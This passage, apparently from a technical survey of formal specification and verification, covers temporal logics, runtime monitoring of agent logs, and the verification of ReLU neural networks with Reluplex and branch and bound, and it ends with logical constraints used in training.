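Biere and colleagues tested the method on circuits they picked because BDDs handle them badly. One was a 16-bit multiplier, which they checked one output bit at a time. One BDD-based checker ran for more than 17 hours on the eighth bit, and an improved version exceeded a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. One of the SAT solvers finished all sixteen bits in about 18 minutes. On a mutual-exclusion circuit, they could show only that no counterexample of length 5 or 10 existed, and they said this did not completely verify the liveness property. After they removed some fairness assumptions to create a fault, the solvers found a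 counterexample almost immediately. *Bounded Model Checking* (Cimatti, 2003) describes the technique as a complement to BDDs that is good at finding logical errors in systems too complex for the alternatives.

### Measured signals and the robustness score

Cars, robots and analogue circuits produce quantities that vary continuously. Nickovic explains in his thesis that formally verifying all but trivial continuous systems remained very difficult, so he turned to monitoring individual simulations. Engineers already inspected simulations with hand-written scripts, and simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit could take hours or days. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for this monitoring.

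STL changes LTL in two ways. Its atomic propositions include inequalities over measured values, such as `x < 6`, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. `F[0,600] φ` requires φ at some point within the next 600 time units, and `G[0,300] φ` requires it throughout the next 300. The intervals come from earlier real-time logics, among them metric temporal logic (MTL). Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give the example of a signal x that must always stay between −6 and 6. In addition, whenever a trigger switches on, x must settle between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300:

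`G(|x| < 6 ∧ (trigger switches on → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1))`

Their offline monitor first determines when each inequality is true, then uses those results to find when each larger part of the formula is true, until it reaches the whole formula. They applied the method to the design of a flash memory and to a memory interface.

A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish a car that kept a distance of 50 metres from one that missed a collision by a centimetre. Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, in *Work-in-Progress*, credit two papers with the modern remedy, Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. The remedy is a *robustness* score, a number that measures how far a trace is from the boundary between satisfying and violating a formula. In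 its basic form, the score follows these rules:

| Formula | Score at a given moment |
|---|---|
| `x > c` | x − c |
| `¬φ` | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| `φ ∧ ψ` | the smaller of the two scores |
| `φ ∨ ψ` | the larger of the two scores |
| `G φ` | the smallest score of φ from that moment on |
| `F φ` | the largest score of φ from that moment on |

Suppose the requirement is "distance always above 2" and the samples are 5, 3 and 2.5. The margins are 3, 1 and 0.5, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.5. The trace satisfies the formula if the score is positive and doesn't if it is negative, but a score of exactly 0 could mean either. Because the score here is 0.5, the verdict would be the same if every measurement were off by less than 0.5.

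Because the score changes gradually as the signal changes, an optimisation program can use it to search for inputs that violate a requirement. The program varies the inputs to a simulation and keeps the changes that lower the score, until a score below zero gives it a counterexample. Engineers call this *falsification*. A program can also raise the score to find control inputs that satisfy a requirement with some margin.

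The score depends only on the worst moment, so a trace that stays at 2.5 throughout also scores 0.5. If a formula combines a distance in metres with a speed in kilometres per hour, taking the smaller margin compares two different units, and changing metres to centimetres can change which requirement determines the score. The score also covers only the samples, so the distance may have dipped to 1.8 between two measurements without affecting it. Donzé and Maler also define measures of how far a trace is from the boundary in time, which matter for requirements with deadlines.

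The final score of a recording that is still in progress is not yet known. After samples of 5, 3 and 2.5, later samples can lower the score but cannot raise it, so the final score can be anything up to 0.5. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) deals with scores for partial recordings.

### When the record ends

The same difficulty exists for LTL, which is defined over infinite traces. Planning researchers had long used LTL formulas for plans that end, often without examining how a finite trace changes the formulas' meaning. De Giacomo and Vardi examined this in 2013 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Their logic LTLf has the same formulas as LTL, but G covers the moments up to the end of the trace, and F and U require the awaited event to occur by then. `X φ` requires that a next moment exists and that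 φ is true there.

Some formulas therefore change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, `G F heartbeat` requires a heartbeat signal to keep recurring forever. On a finite trace, it requires only that the last entry be a heartbeat, because no later entry exists in which the signal could occur. `F G heartbeat` reduces to the same condition. An agent that stayed silent all day and sent one signal at the end would satisfy both formulas.

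The next operator, `X`, also needs care on finite records. A shop might forbid a refund immediately after a login by writing `G(login → X ¬refund)`. If the record ends with a login, this formula is false because there is no next moment. Writing `G(login → ¬X refund)` instead avoids this problem. The two formulas are equivalent on infinite traces.

The notification rule `G(refund → F notify)` keeps a sensible meaning. LTLf treats the record as complete, so a refund without a notification by the end makes the rule false. The other approach treats the record as the beginning of something longer. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart developed it into a three-valued semantics for LTL, with the verdicts satisfied, violated and undecided that the monitors of language-model agents now also use. The two approaches give different verdicts as a session goes on:

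| Record so far | LTLf | Three-valued |
|---|---|---|
| {login} | true | undecided |
| {login}, {refund} | false | undecided |
| {login}, {refund}, {notify} | true | undecided |
| {login}, {refund}, {notify}, {refund} | false | undecided |

The last column stays the same however long the session lasts, because any finite record can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule (a notification, then nothing more) or in a way that violates it (a refund, then nothing more).

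A program can reach this conclusion from the automata of the previous section. It builds one Büchi automaton for the formula and one for its negation, and runs both on the record. It drops every state from which the automaton can accept no continuation. If the formula's automaton has no states left, the verdict is "violated", and if the negation's has none left, it is "satisfied". The automaton for the negation of the notification rule has the states *look* and *pending*. It can stay in *look* whatever it reads, and a later refund can always take it to *pending*, so it never runs out of states. For the login rule, the first login or the first read settles the verdict. Maler, Nickovic and Pnueli note that such a moment is easy to recognise if the monitor's automaton is as small as possible, because the automaton enters a state it never leaves once the verdict is settled.

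The right approach depends on whether the agent's run is over. Dantas and colleagues use LTLf for agents' plans, since a plan is a finite list of actions. In a live session, LTLf would raise an alarm after every refund and withdraw it when the notification was sent. The three-valued monitor avoids these false alarms but cannot detect a forgotten notification. Even for a finished session, someone has to decide what counts as the end. If a separate program sends the notifications every night, a record that stops when the customer closes the chat will violate the rule every time.

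LTLf also has limits that don't come from records being finite. De Giacomo and Vardi recall that it cannot express, for example, that a record has an even number of entries, which regular expressions can. They propose LDLf, which combines LTLf with regular expressions. Although LDLf is more expressive, checking whether a formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete for both logics.

### Rules about the past

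Many rules for agents concern what must have happened before an action. The past operators that Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck added to LTL suit these rules, and a rule written with them has a definite verdict when the agent acts.

| Formula | True at position i if |
|---|---|
| `Y φ` (previous) | i > 0 and φ is true at position i − 1 |
| `O φ` (once) | φ is true at some position j ≤ i |
| `H φ` (historically) | φ is true at every position j ≤ i |
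| `φ S ψ` (since) | ψ is true at some position j ≤ i, and φ is true at every position after j up to i |

In this notation, the past-time login rule from the previous section is `G(read → O login)`. If customers can also log out, the shop can use the stricter `G(read → (¬logout S login))`, which requires a login with no logout since.

A monitor does not have to keep the session's history to check this. `φ S ψ` is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and `φ S ψ` was true at the previous moment. One stored bit is therefore enough for each such operator:

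| Event | `¬logout S login` | Is a read allowed now? |
|---|---|---|
| login | true | yes |
| read | true | yes, so the agent complies |
| logout | false | no |
| read | false | no, so the agent violates the rule |

The monitor can also do the calculation before the agent makes a tool call, as if the call had already happened, so rules of this form are convenient for blocking tool calls.

Formulas that use only past operators, judged at the end of a finite trace, can express the same properties as LTLf. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, 2020) reports an exponential improvement over LTLf in computing the deterministic automaton, which has exactly one move for each event. Translating between the two forms takes a lot of computation, so users benefit only if they write the rule in past form from the start.

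### Rules about particular people and times

Suppose the shop also pays suppliers, and a manager must approve each payee no more than 24 hours before a payment. The formula `G(pay → O approve)` requires only that some approval has occurred by the time of each payment. It allows a payment to Bob after an approval of Ann, or a payment today after an approval last year. With a fixed list of suppliers, the shop could add an atomic proposition for each name, but it would have to rewrite the specification for each new supplier.

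Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables that range over values in the record, together with time intervals like those of MTL. David Basin, Felix Klaedtke and colleagues published a monitoring algorithm for it in 2008. The shop's rule becomes:

`G ∀p (pay(p) → O[0,24h] approve(p))`

In words, for every payee p, a payment to p requires an approval of the same p within the past 24 hours. A propositional monitor stores one bit for `O approve`. An MFOTL monitor stores a table of the payees for whom the corresponding part of the formula is currently true, with the times of their approvals:

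| Time | Event | Payees approved in the past 24 hours | Verdict on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | approve(Ann) | Ann | |
| Monday 15:00 | pay(Ann) | Ann | allowed |
| Monday 16:00 | pay(Bob) | Ann | violation |
| Tuesday 10:00 | pay(Ann) | none | violation |

The monitor deletes approvals after 24 hours, so the size of the table depends on how many payees managers approve in a day, not on the length of the log. Some formulas can't be checked with finite tables. The condition "p has no approval" is true of every possible name except a few, and a monitor cannot list all those names. Monitors that use finite tables therefore restrict where negation may appear. They can still check the shop's rule, because the monitor starts with the payees of the current payment and removes those in the table. If any payee remains, the payment violates the rule.

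The shop gains variables with MFOTL but loses a general test for contradictions. A program can always decide whether an LTL specification contradicts itself, and that check exposed the mistake in `G(read → login)`. No program can decide this for every MFOTL specification, because MFOTL includes ordinary first-order logic. A monitor may therefore run for months on a rule that no record could satisfy.

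## 2010 to 2019: proving input-output constraints on neural networks

A trained network that computes one answer from one input has no steps over time, so an input-output constraint, such as the limit rule for the shop's scoring network, is enough to specify it. SMT solvers could handle inequalities before anyone tried them on neural networks.

Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) was an early attempt to prove that a network's output always stays within given bounds. Their program replaces the smooth S-shaped curves in the network with approximations made of straight pieces. If the approximate network stays within the bounds, so does the real one. If a counterexample is spurious, meaning that it exists only in the approximation, the program refines the approximation and tries again.

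The method worked only on very small networks. *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Tacchella, 2011) reported that the formulas were so hard that the best solvers of the time were of little practical use. *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016), a post on the blog decomposition.al, described the network in the 2010 case study as tiny and doubted that the technique would scale. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units, the units between a network's inputs and its outputs. The paper's own tool, also called Reluplex, proved properties of networks with 300 hidden units.

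### A choice between two linear cases

Each unit in a network multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. Training sets the weights and constants. Reluplex handles networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

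Without activation functions, the whole network would be a single linear function. Linear programming could then check a linear constraint quickly, because it finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, or shows that none exist, in polynomial time. A ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces:

`(x ≥ 0 ∧ y = x) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0)`

The unit is *active* in the first case and *inactive* in the second. To check a property, a program combines this formula for every ReLU with an equation for every weighted sum, the condition on the inputs, and the negation of the condition on the outputs. As in the propositional checks, any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds for every input in the region. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, note that network verifiers accept only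 searches of this kind, so software first has to rewrite every "for all inputs" as a search for a counterexample.

Once a program has chosen a case for each ReLU, only linear constraints remain. But n units have 2^n combinations of cases, just as a truth table for n propositions has 2^n rows. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues found that solvers which treat each ReLU as an ordinary "or" run into this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory.

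### One proof in full

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

`y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)`

The claim is that y ≤ 1. With names for the intermediate values, the solver receives this formula:

```
inputs:      0 ≤ a ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ b ≤ 1
sums:      ∧ u = a − b ∧ v = b − a
units:     ∧ p = max(0, u) ∧ q = max(0, v)
output:    ∧ y = p + q
violation: ∧ y > 1
```

The cheapest approach is to work out a range for each value from the ranges before it:

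| Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 1 |
| u and v | −1 | 1 |
| p and q | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 2 |

These ranges show only that y ≤ 2, which neither proves the claim nor provides a counterexample. For y to be 2, a − b and b − a would both have to be 1, which is impossible because one is the negative of the other. The calculation doesn't account for this because it computes the ranges of u and v separately.

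Now split on the sign of a − b:

- If a − b ≥ 0, the first unit is active, so p = a − b. The second receives b − a, which is at most 0, so q = 0. Then y = a − b, and since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, y ≤ 1.
- If a − b ≤ 0, the units change places. Now p = 0 and q = b − a, so y = b − a, which is again at most 1.

Both cases contradict y > 1. Every input belongs to at least one of them, so the claim holds for all infinitely many inputs. Two units have four combinations of cases, but one split was enough here because the sign of a − b determines which case each unit is in.

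If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, a = 1 and b = 0. The violation must be written as the strict inequality y > 1, because a search for y ≥ 1 would return the same input, where y is exactly 1 and the original claim is true.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The table of ranges is an example of *bound propagation*. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, a program uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the lowest value. One pass through the network gives bounds for every unit.

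Even bounds that don't prove the property can shorten the search. If the value entering a ReLU is always positive, the program can replace the unit with y = x. If the value is always negative, the unit's output is always 0. The program only needs to split units whose incoming value can have either sign.

More careful bounds keep track of how values depend on the inputs, which separate ranges do not. When u lies between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, u) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so p ≤ (u + 1)/2. In the same way, q ≤ (v + 1)/2. Since v = −u, adding the two bounds cancels u and gives y ≤ 1. These linear bounds prove the example without any split. On larger networks they are still inexact, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

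*Branch and bound* combines bounds with splits:

1. Compute bounds for the whole input region. If they rule out a violation, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an undecided ReLU and make two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
3. Compute new bounds in each subproblem. Drop a subproblem if the bounds rule out a violation, and split it again if they don't.
4. If a subproblem contains an actual violation, return it as a counterexample.

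In the example, the subproblem a − b ≥ 0 changes the range of u to [0, 1] and the range of v to [−1, 0]. Then q is 0 and p is at most 1, so even the simple ranges give y ≤ 1. The other subproblem works the same way.

In the worst case, branch and bound still visits all 2^n combinations, but dropping a subproblem early removes every combination below it. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs before tighter bounds settled the rest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a winning tool that still combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

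### Writing the choice as an integer

*Mixed-integer programming* extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. It can express a ReLU with a variable z that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. For p = max(0, u) the constraints are:

```
p ≥ 0        p ≤ M·z
p ≥ u        p ≤ u + M·(1 − z)
```

M is a constant at least as large as the maximum absolute value of u. If z = 1, the two constraints that contain u force p = u. If z = 0, the upper pair forces p = 0. In each case the remaining constraint with M has no effect.

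A solver usually begins by letting z be any number between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program, and then branches on the variables whose values in the solution are fractional. The choice of M affects how much branching is needed. In the worked example, M = 1 is large enough, and the first linear program is sufficient to prove that y ≤ 1. With M = 10, the first linear program allows p = q = 5 and y = 10, so the solver has to branch.

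Too small a value of M is worse. M = 0.5 would exclude every input where a and b differ by more than 0.5, so the solver would "prove" the false claim that y ≤ 0.5. A safe M requires bounds on every unit, which bound propagation can supply. Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that such bounds are guaranteed in general only if the specification limits every input.

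### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. One half of the argument shows that networks can imitate propositional formulas. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

`1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)`

is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "x1 or x2 or x3". A final unit adds the results of all such clauses. If there are ten clauses, the sum is 10 exactly when the inputs make every clause true. A method that quickly answered "can this output be 10?" for every network would therefore also be a fast method for every satisfiability problem of this kind, and nobody knows one.

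The difficulty is that network inputs can be fractions. Katz and colleagues added a few units to each input that were meant to accept only values very close to 0 or 1. But Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that these units accept every value in between too. Their replacement requires

`ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0`

The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, just as the worked example computes the distance between a and b. The equation is true only when x is 0 or 1.

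The other half of the argument is to show that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and check the guess with linear programming. Their proof also implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. Without that limit, the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

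Both repairs confirm the result, which the flaws did not put in doubt. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a method may still be fast enough on the networks engineers build.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. Simplex starts with values that may break some of the inequalities and adjusts them until they satisfy every inequality or it shows that no values can. Their extension, Reluplex (from "ReLU with simplex"), also lets a ReLU's output be temporarily wrong for its input and repairs it later.

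Their small example is a network with one input x and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The search runs as follows:

1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two units, so the program raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The value entering that unit is still 0, and ReLU(0) is not 0.5. The program raises the incoming value to 0.5.
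4. The incoming value must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.

All constraints now hold, so the program has found a solution without splitting on either ReLU. On real networks, Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused a contradiction, Reluplex can undo splits eight, seven and six at once.

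In a first test, Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple problems about two aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours for each. Among the general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems, solved three within about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The comparison may understate how well mixed-integer programming can perform, because the encoding for Gurobi used a very large constant M, which makes the first linear program weak.

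### The aircraft networks

The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system recommends one of five actions: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing it with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

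There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous recommendations and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores each action, and the action with the *lowest* score is the recommendation.

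Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To get proofs instead, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties as input-output constraints. Here are two of them, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

```
distant intruder:
  ρ ≥ 55947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60
  → score(clear) ≤ 1500

head-on approach:
  1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10
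  ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960
  → score(clear) is not the lowest
```

In words, if the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must score at most 1500. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not recommend "clear of conflict".

Another property applied to one network, for cases where the vertical separation is large and the previous recommendation was a weak left turn. It required the network to either repeat that recommendation or change to "clear of conflict" for intruders in a certain region. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining.

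| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant intruder | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | about 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Head-on approach | 42 | proved for all | about 8 hours |
| After a weak left | 1 | counterexample | about 11 hours |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer | ran out of time |

The 41 proofs for the distant intruder took about 1.5 million splits in total, a negligible fraction of the 2^300 combinations possible in principle for each network. Proof times varied widely between properties even though the networks had the same size and shape, so the number of ReLUs alone does not determine how hard a proof will be.

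Another property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged these failures acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous recommendation, even for a distant intruder. The counterexamples therefore revealed a problem with the formula.

Each of the ten properties concerns one recommendation at one moment, but whether the aircraft collide depends on how both move afterwards, so proving the properties does not establish that they will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with an existing analysis of safe regions to establish that. Later researchers modelled the controller together with its environment and checked their behaviour over many steps.

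### Sound and complete methods

A method is *sound* if it never reports "holds" for a property that fails. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. In the worked example, simple ranges are sound because the true value of y always lies inside the calculated range, but they are incomplete because they give no answer for y ≤ 1 however long the program runs.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? |
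|---|---|---|
| One pass of bound propagation | yes | no |
| Branch and bound that can split every ReLU | yes | yes |
| Mixed-integer programming with a large enough M | yes | yes |
| Testing many inputs and reporting "holds" if all pass | no | yes |

The second and third rows assume exact arithmetic. The branch and bound row also assumes that the program solves the linear problem exactly after fixing every ReLU. The last row shows that completeness alone is worth little, since a program that always returns "holds" also reaches a definite answer.

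A complete method can still run out of time, as Reluplex did on some of the aircraft properties. An engineer may prefer to start with an incomplete method that finishes in seconds and try a complete one only where the first gives no answer.

Some methods are sound only under an extra assumption. Katz and colleagues discuss a 2016 method by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues that replaces a region of inputs with a finite set of points. A finding of no violation holds for the whole region only if those points represent it correctly.

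Rounding is another weakness. Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but the program that ran the aircraft tests used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Computing with exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error and restored its equations when the error exceeded one millionth. The researchers said this increased confidence but did not guarantee soundness. The problem remains in 2026. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on numerical details of how the network runs.

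### Local robustness

The aircraft properties could be written down because each input has a clear meaning. Nobody can write "if the picture shows a stop sign" as inequalities over the brightness of pixels. But it is easy to require that small changes to a given picture leave the network's answer unchanged. This requirement matters because a small, deliberately chosen change can make a network misclassify an input it had classified correctly. The changed input is called an *adversarial example*.

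A network is *δ-locally robust* at an input c if it gives the same answer for every input whose coordinates each differ from those of c by at most δ. For one of the aircraft networks, if the recommendation at c is a weak left turn, the constraint is:

```
|x1 − c1| ≤ δ ∧ … ∧ |x5 − c5| ≤ δ
→ score(weak left) is the lowest
```

This is an ordinary input-output constraint, and the same methods apply. The program searches the box for an input where some other action has a score at least as low. There are four other actions, so it can run a separate search for each.

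Katz and colleagues tested five points on one network with five values of δ. At the first point, Reluplex found adversarial examples for δ = 0.05 and above, and proved that none exist for δ = 0.025. At the fifth point it proved robustness for every value tested, but the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. A larger box usually leaves more ReLUs undecided.

The constraint does not specify the correct answer. If the network wrongly recommends "clear of conflict" at c, a proof of robustness shows only that it makes the same mistake throughout the box. A network that gives the same answer to every input is robust everywhere. Someone therefore has to establish the correct answer at c separately, for example from a human label or the lookup table.

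A proof also covers only the chosen boxes. If each of five inputs ranges from 0 to 1, a box with δ = 0.025 is 0.05 wide in each direction and covers 0.05^5 of the space, so covering all of it would take more than three million boxes. Pictures have thousands of inputs, which makes full coverage infeasible. Proofs of robustness around a thousand test pictures are evidence about those pictures and their immediate surroundings, and the next picture from a camera will almost certainly lie outside all the boxes.

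Robustness is also not always desirable. If the shop's refund limit is 500, the network should change its answer just above 500. A proof that it gives the same answer from 499 to 501 would show that it either breaks the limit or refuses refunds the shop wants to pay. The right δ depends on how far c is from a point where the correct answer changes, so Katz and colleagues expected that engineers would have to set acceptable thresholds for each point separately.

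They also defined a global version, which requires *any* two inputs within δ of each other to produce similar scores. A program checks this by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small box. Katz and colleagues could prove this property only for small networks.

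## 2017 to 2023: logical specifications used in training

Counterexamples like those from Reluplex show engineers where a network breaks a rule but do not repair the network. Ordinary training uses examples with known answers, so a rule affects the network only through examples that happen to illustrate it. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups used the rule's logical formula itself to shape the system. Some of their methods guarantee that the system follows the rule, though one guarantee holds only if a description of the system's surroundings is accurate. Other methods only make violations rarer.

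### A penalty for breaking a formula

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the desired ones. The loss has to change gradually with the parameters so that the training program can calculate which small changes reduce it. A true-or-false result from checking a logical specification does not work as a loss, because most small parameter changes don't affect it.

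Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, replace the verdict on whether a formula is satisfied with a probability. They treat each output of the network as the probability that one atomic proposition is true, independently of the others. The *semantic loss* is minus the logarithm of the resulting probability that the formula is satisfied.

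Take the formula "exactly one of three propositions is true" and a network with the outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Three rows of the truth table satisfy the formula:

| True proposition | Probability of the row |
|---|---|
| only the first | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| only the second | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| only the third | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

The rows add up to 0.488, so the loss is −ln 0.488, or about 0.72. Raising the first output to 0.7 would increase the sum to 0.506, and lowering the third to 0.1 would increase it to 0.514. Training therefore pushes the largest output up and the others down. The loss reaches 0 when any one output is 1 and the others are 0.

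Because the loss doesn't depend on which answer is correct, it also works on unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with only 100 labelled pictures, and applied the constraint "exactly one of ten" to the unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. Much of this gain comes from making the network more confident in a single answer, since an older penalty on uncertain answers, which uses no logic, reached 96.3%. When all the pictures were labelled, the formula made almost no difference, because the network already satisfied it nearly every time.

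A harder test used a formula that networks rarely satisfy by themselves. The input was a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing and two marked points, and the network had to select the connections on the shortest path between the points. The formula required the selected connections to form some path between them. Xu and colleagues used 1,600 examples and kept a fifth of them for the final test:

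| Result on test examples | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| individual connections correct | 85.91% | 83.14% |
| selection forms a valid path | 6.99% | 69.89% |
| whole shortest path correct | 5.62% | 28.51% |

A complete grid of this size has 24 connections, so a network can get most of them right and still almost never produce a valid path. The formula made valid paths ten times as common. But about 41% of the answers were valid paths but not the correct one, because the formula did not require the shortest path.

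Adding up rows one by one is too slow for a formula like this. Xu and colleagues convert the formula into a circuit of *and* and *or* gates, then replace each *and* with multiplication and each *or* with addition. This gives the right probability only if the branches of every *or* exclude each other and the parts of every *and* share no propositions. Otherwise the program would count some rows twice or multiply probabilities that are not independent. Computing the loss then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but some formulas are hard to convert.

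An alternative is to replace the connectives with arithmetic, as fuzzy logic does. The result then depends on how the formula is written. If *and* means multiplication, "x and x" has the value x², although it means the same as x. The semantic loss is the same for all equivalent formulas.

Even so, the semantic loss is a soft penalty. The program multiplies it by a weight and adds it to the ordinary loss, so some violations can remain if they allow better answers elsewhere. In the grid test, 30% of the answers still violated the formula. The penalty also applies only to inputs seen in training, so a shop that trained its scoring network with a penalty for breaking the limit rule would still need a separate proof that no amount over the limit leads to "approve".

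### Output layers that cannot break the formula

A different approach is to add a final step to the network that can produce only permitted outputs. To enforce the limit rule, for example, an engineer can compute the "refuse" score for amounts over the limit as

`score(refuse) = score(approve) + ln(1 + e^z)`

where z is whatever number the rest of the network produces. The added term is positive for every z, so "refuse" always wins. The rule holds for every input and for all possible parameters, even before training, and nobody needs a solver to prove it.

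Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, extended this idea to any formula that combines linear inequalities with *and*, *or* and *not*. They first rewrite the formula as a list of alternatives joined by *or*, in which each alternative is a list of inequalities joined by *and*. Each alternative gets its own transformation. For the formula `x ≥ 2 ∨ x ≤ −2`, the two transformations of a raw output z can be 2 + ReLU(z) and −2 − ReLU(−z):

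| Raw output z | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | −3 |

Every entry satisfies the formula. The network also learns to choose between the alternatives. During training, the program calculates the loss for every alternative and weights each loss by the probability of choosing that alternative.

Hoernle and colleagues tested the method on a collection of pictures with 100 classes in 20 groups. For example, maples and oaks both belong to the group "trees". Their formula required the network to give most of the probability, such as 95%, to the classes of a single group. They compared the output layer with an unmodified network and with DL2, an earlier method that adds a penalty based on fuzzy logic:

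| Method | Formula satisfied | Correct group | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified network | 83.8% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| DL2 penalty | 85.8% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| MultiplexNet | 100% | 85.4% | 74.4% |

The output layer satisfied the formula on every picture, while the penalty barely improved on the unmodified network. Accuracy hardly changed. On about 15% of the pictures, MultiplexNet gave most of the probability to the wrong group. The formula allows this because it requires the network to put most of the probability on one group but doesn't specify which.

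The rewriting step can also become impractical. A formula that joins twenty choices of the form "a or b" with *and* expands into more than a million alternatives, and the network would have to learn to choose among them. The method also needs constraints written as inequalities over the network's outputs. Hoernle and colleagues give the example of a rule that dogs have four legs, which nobody knows how to state in terms of pixels, and a picture may not show all the legs.

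### Rewards for progress through an automaton

A semantic loss or an output layer applies to one answer at a time. An agent that acts over many steps usually learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions and a program returns a number, the *reward*, after each one. The agent's surroundings are usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, a Markov chain in which the agent's action affects the probabilities of the next state. The goal of training is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth.

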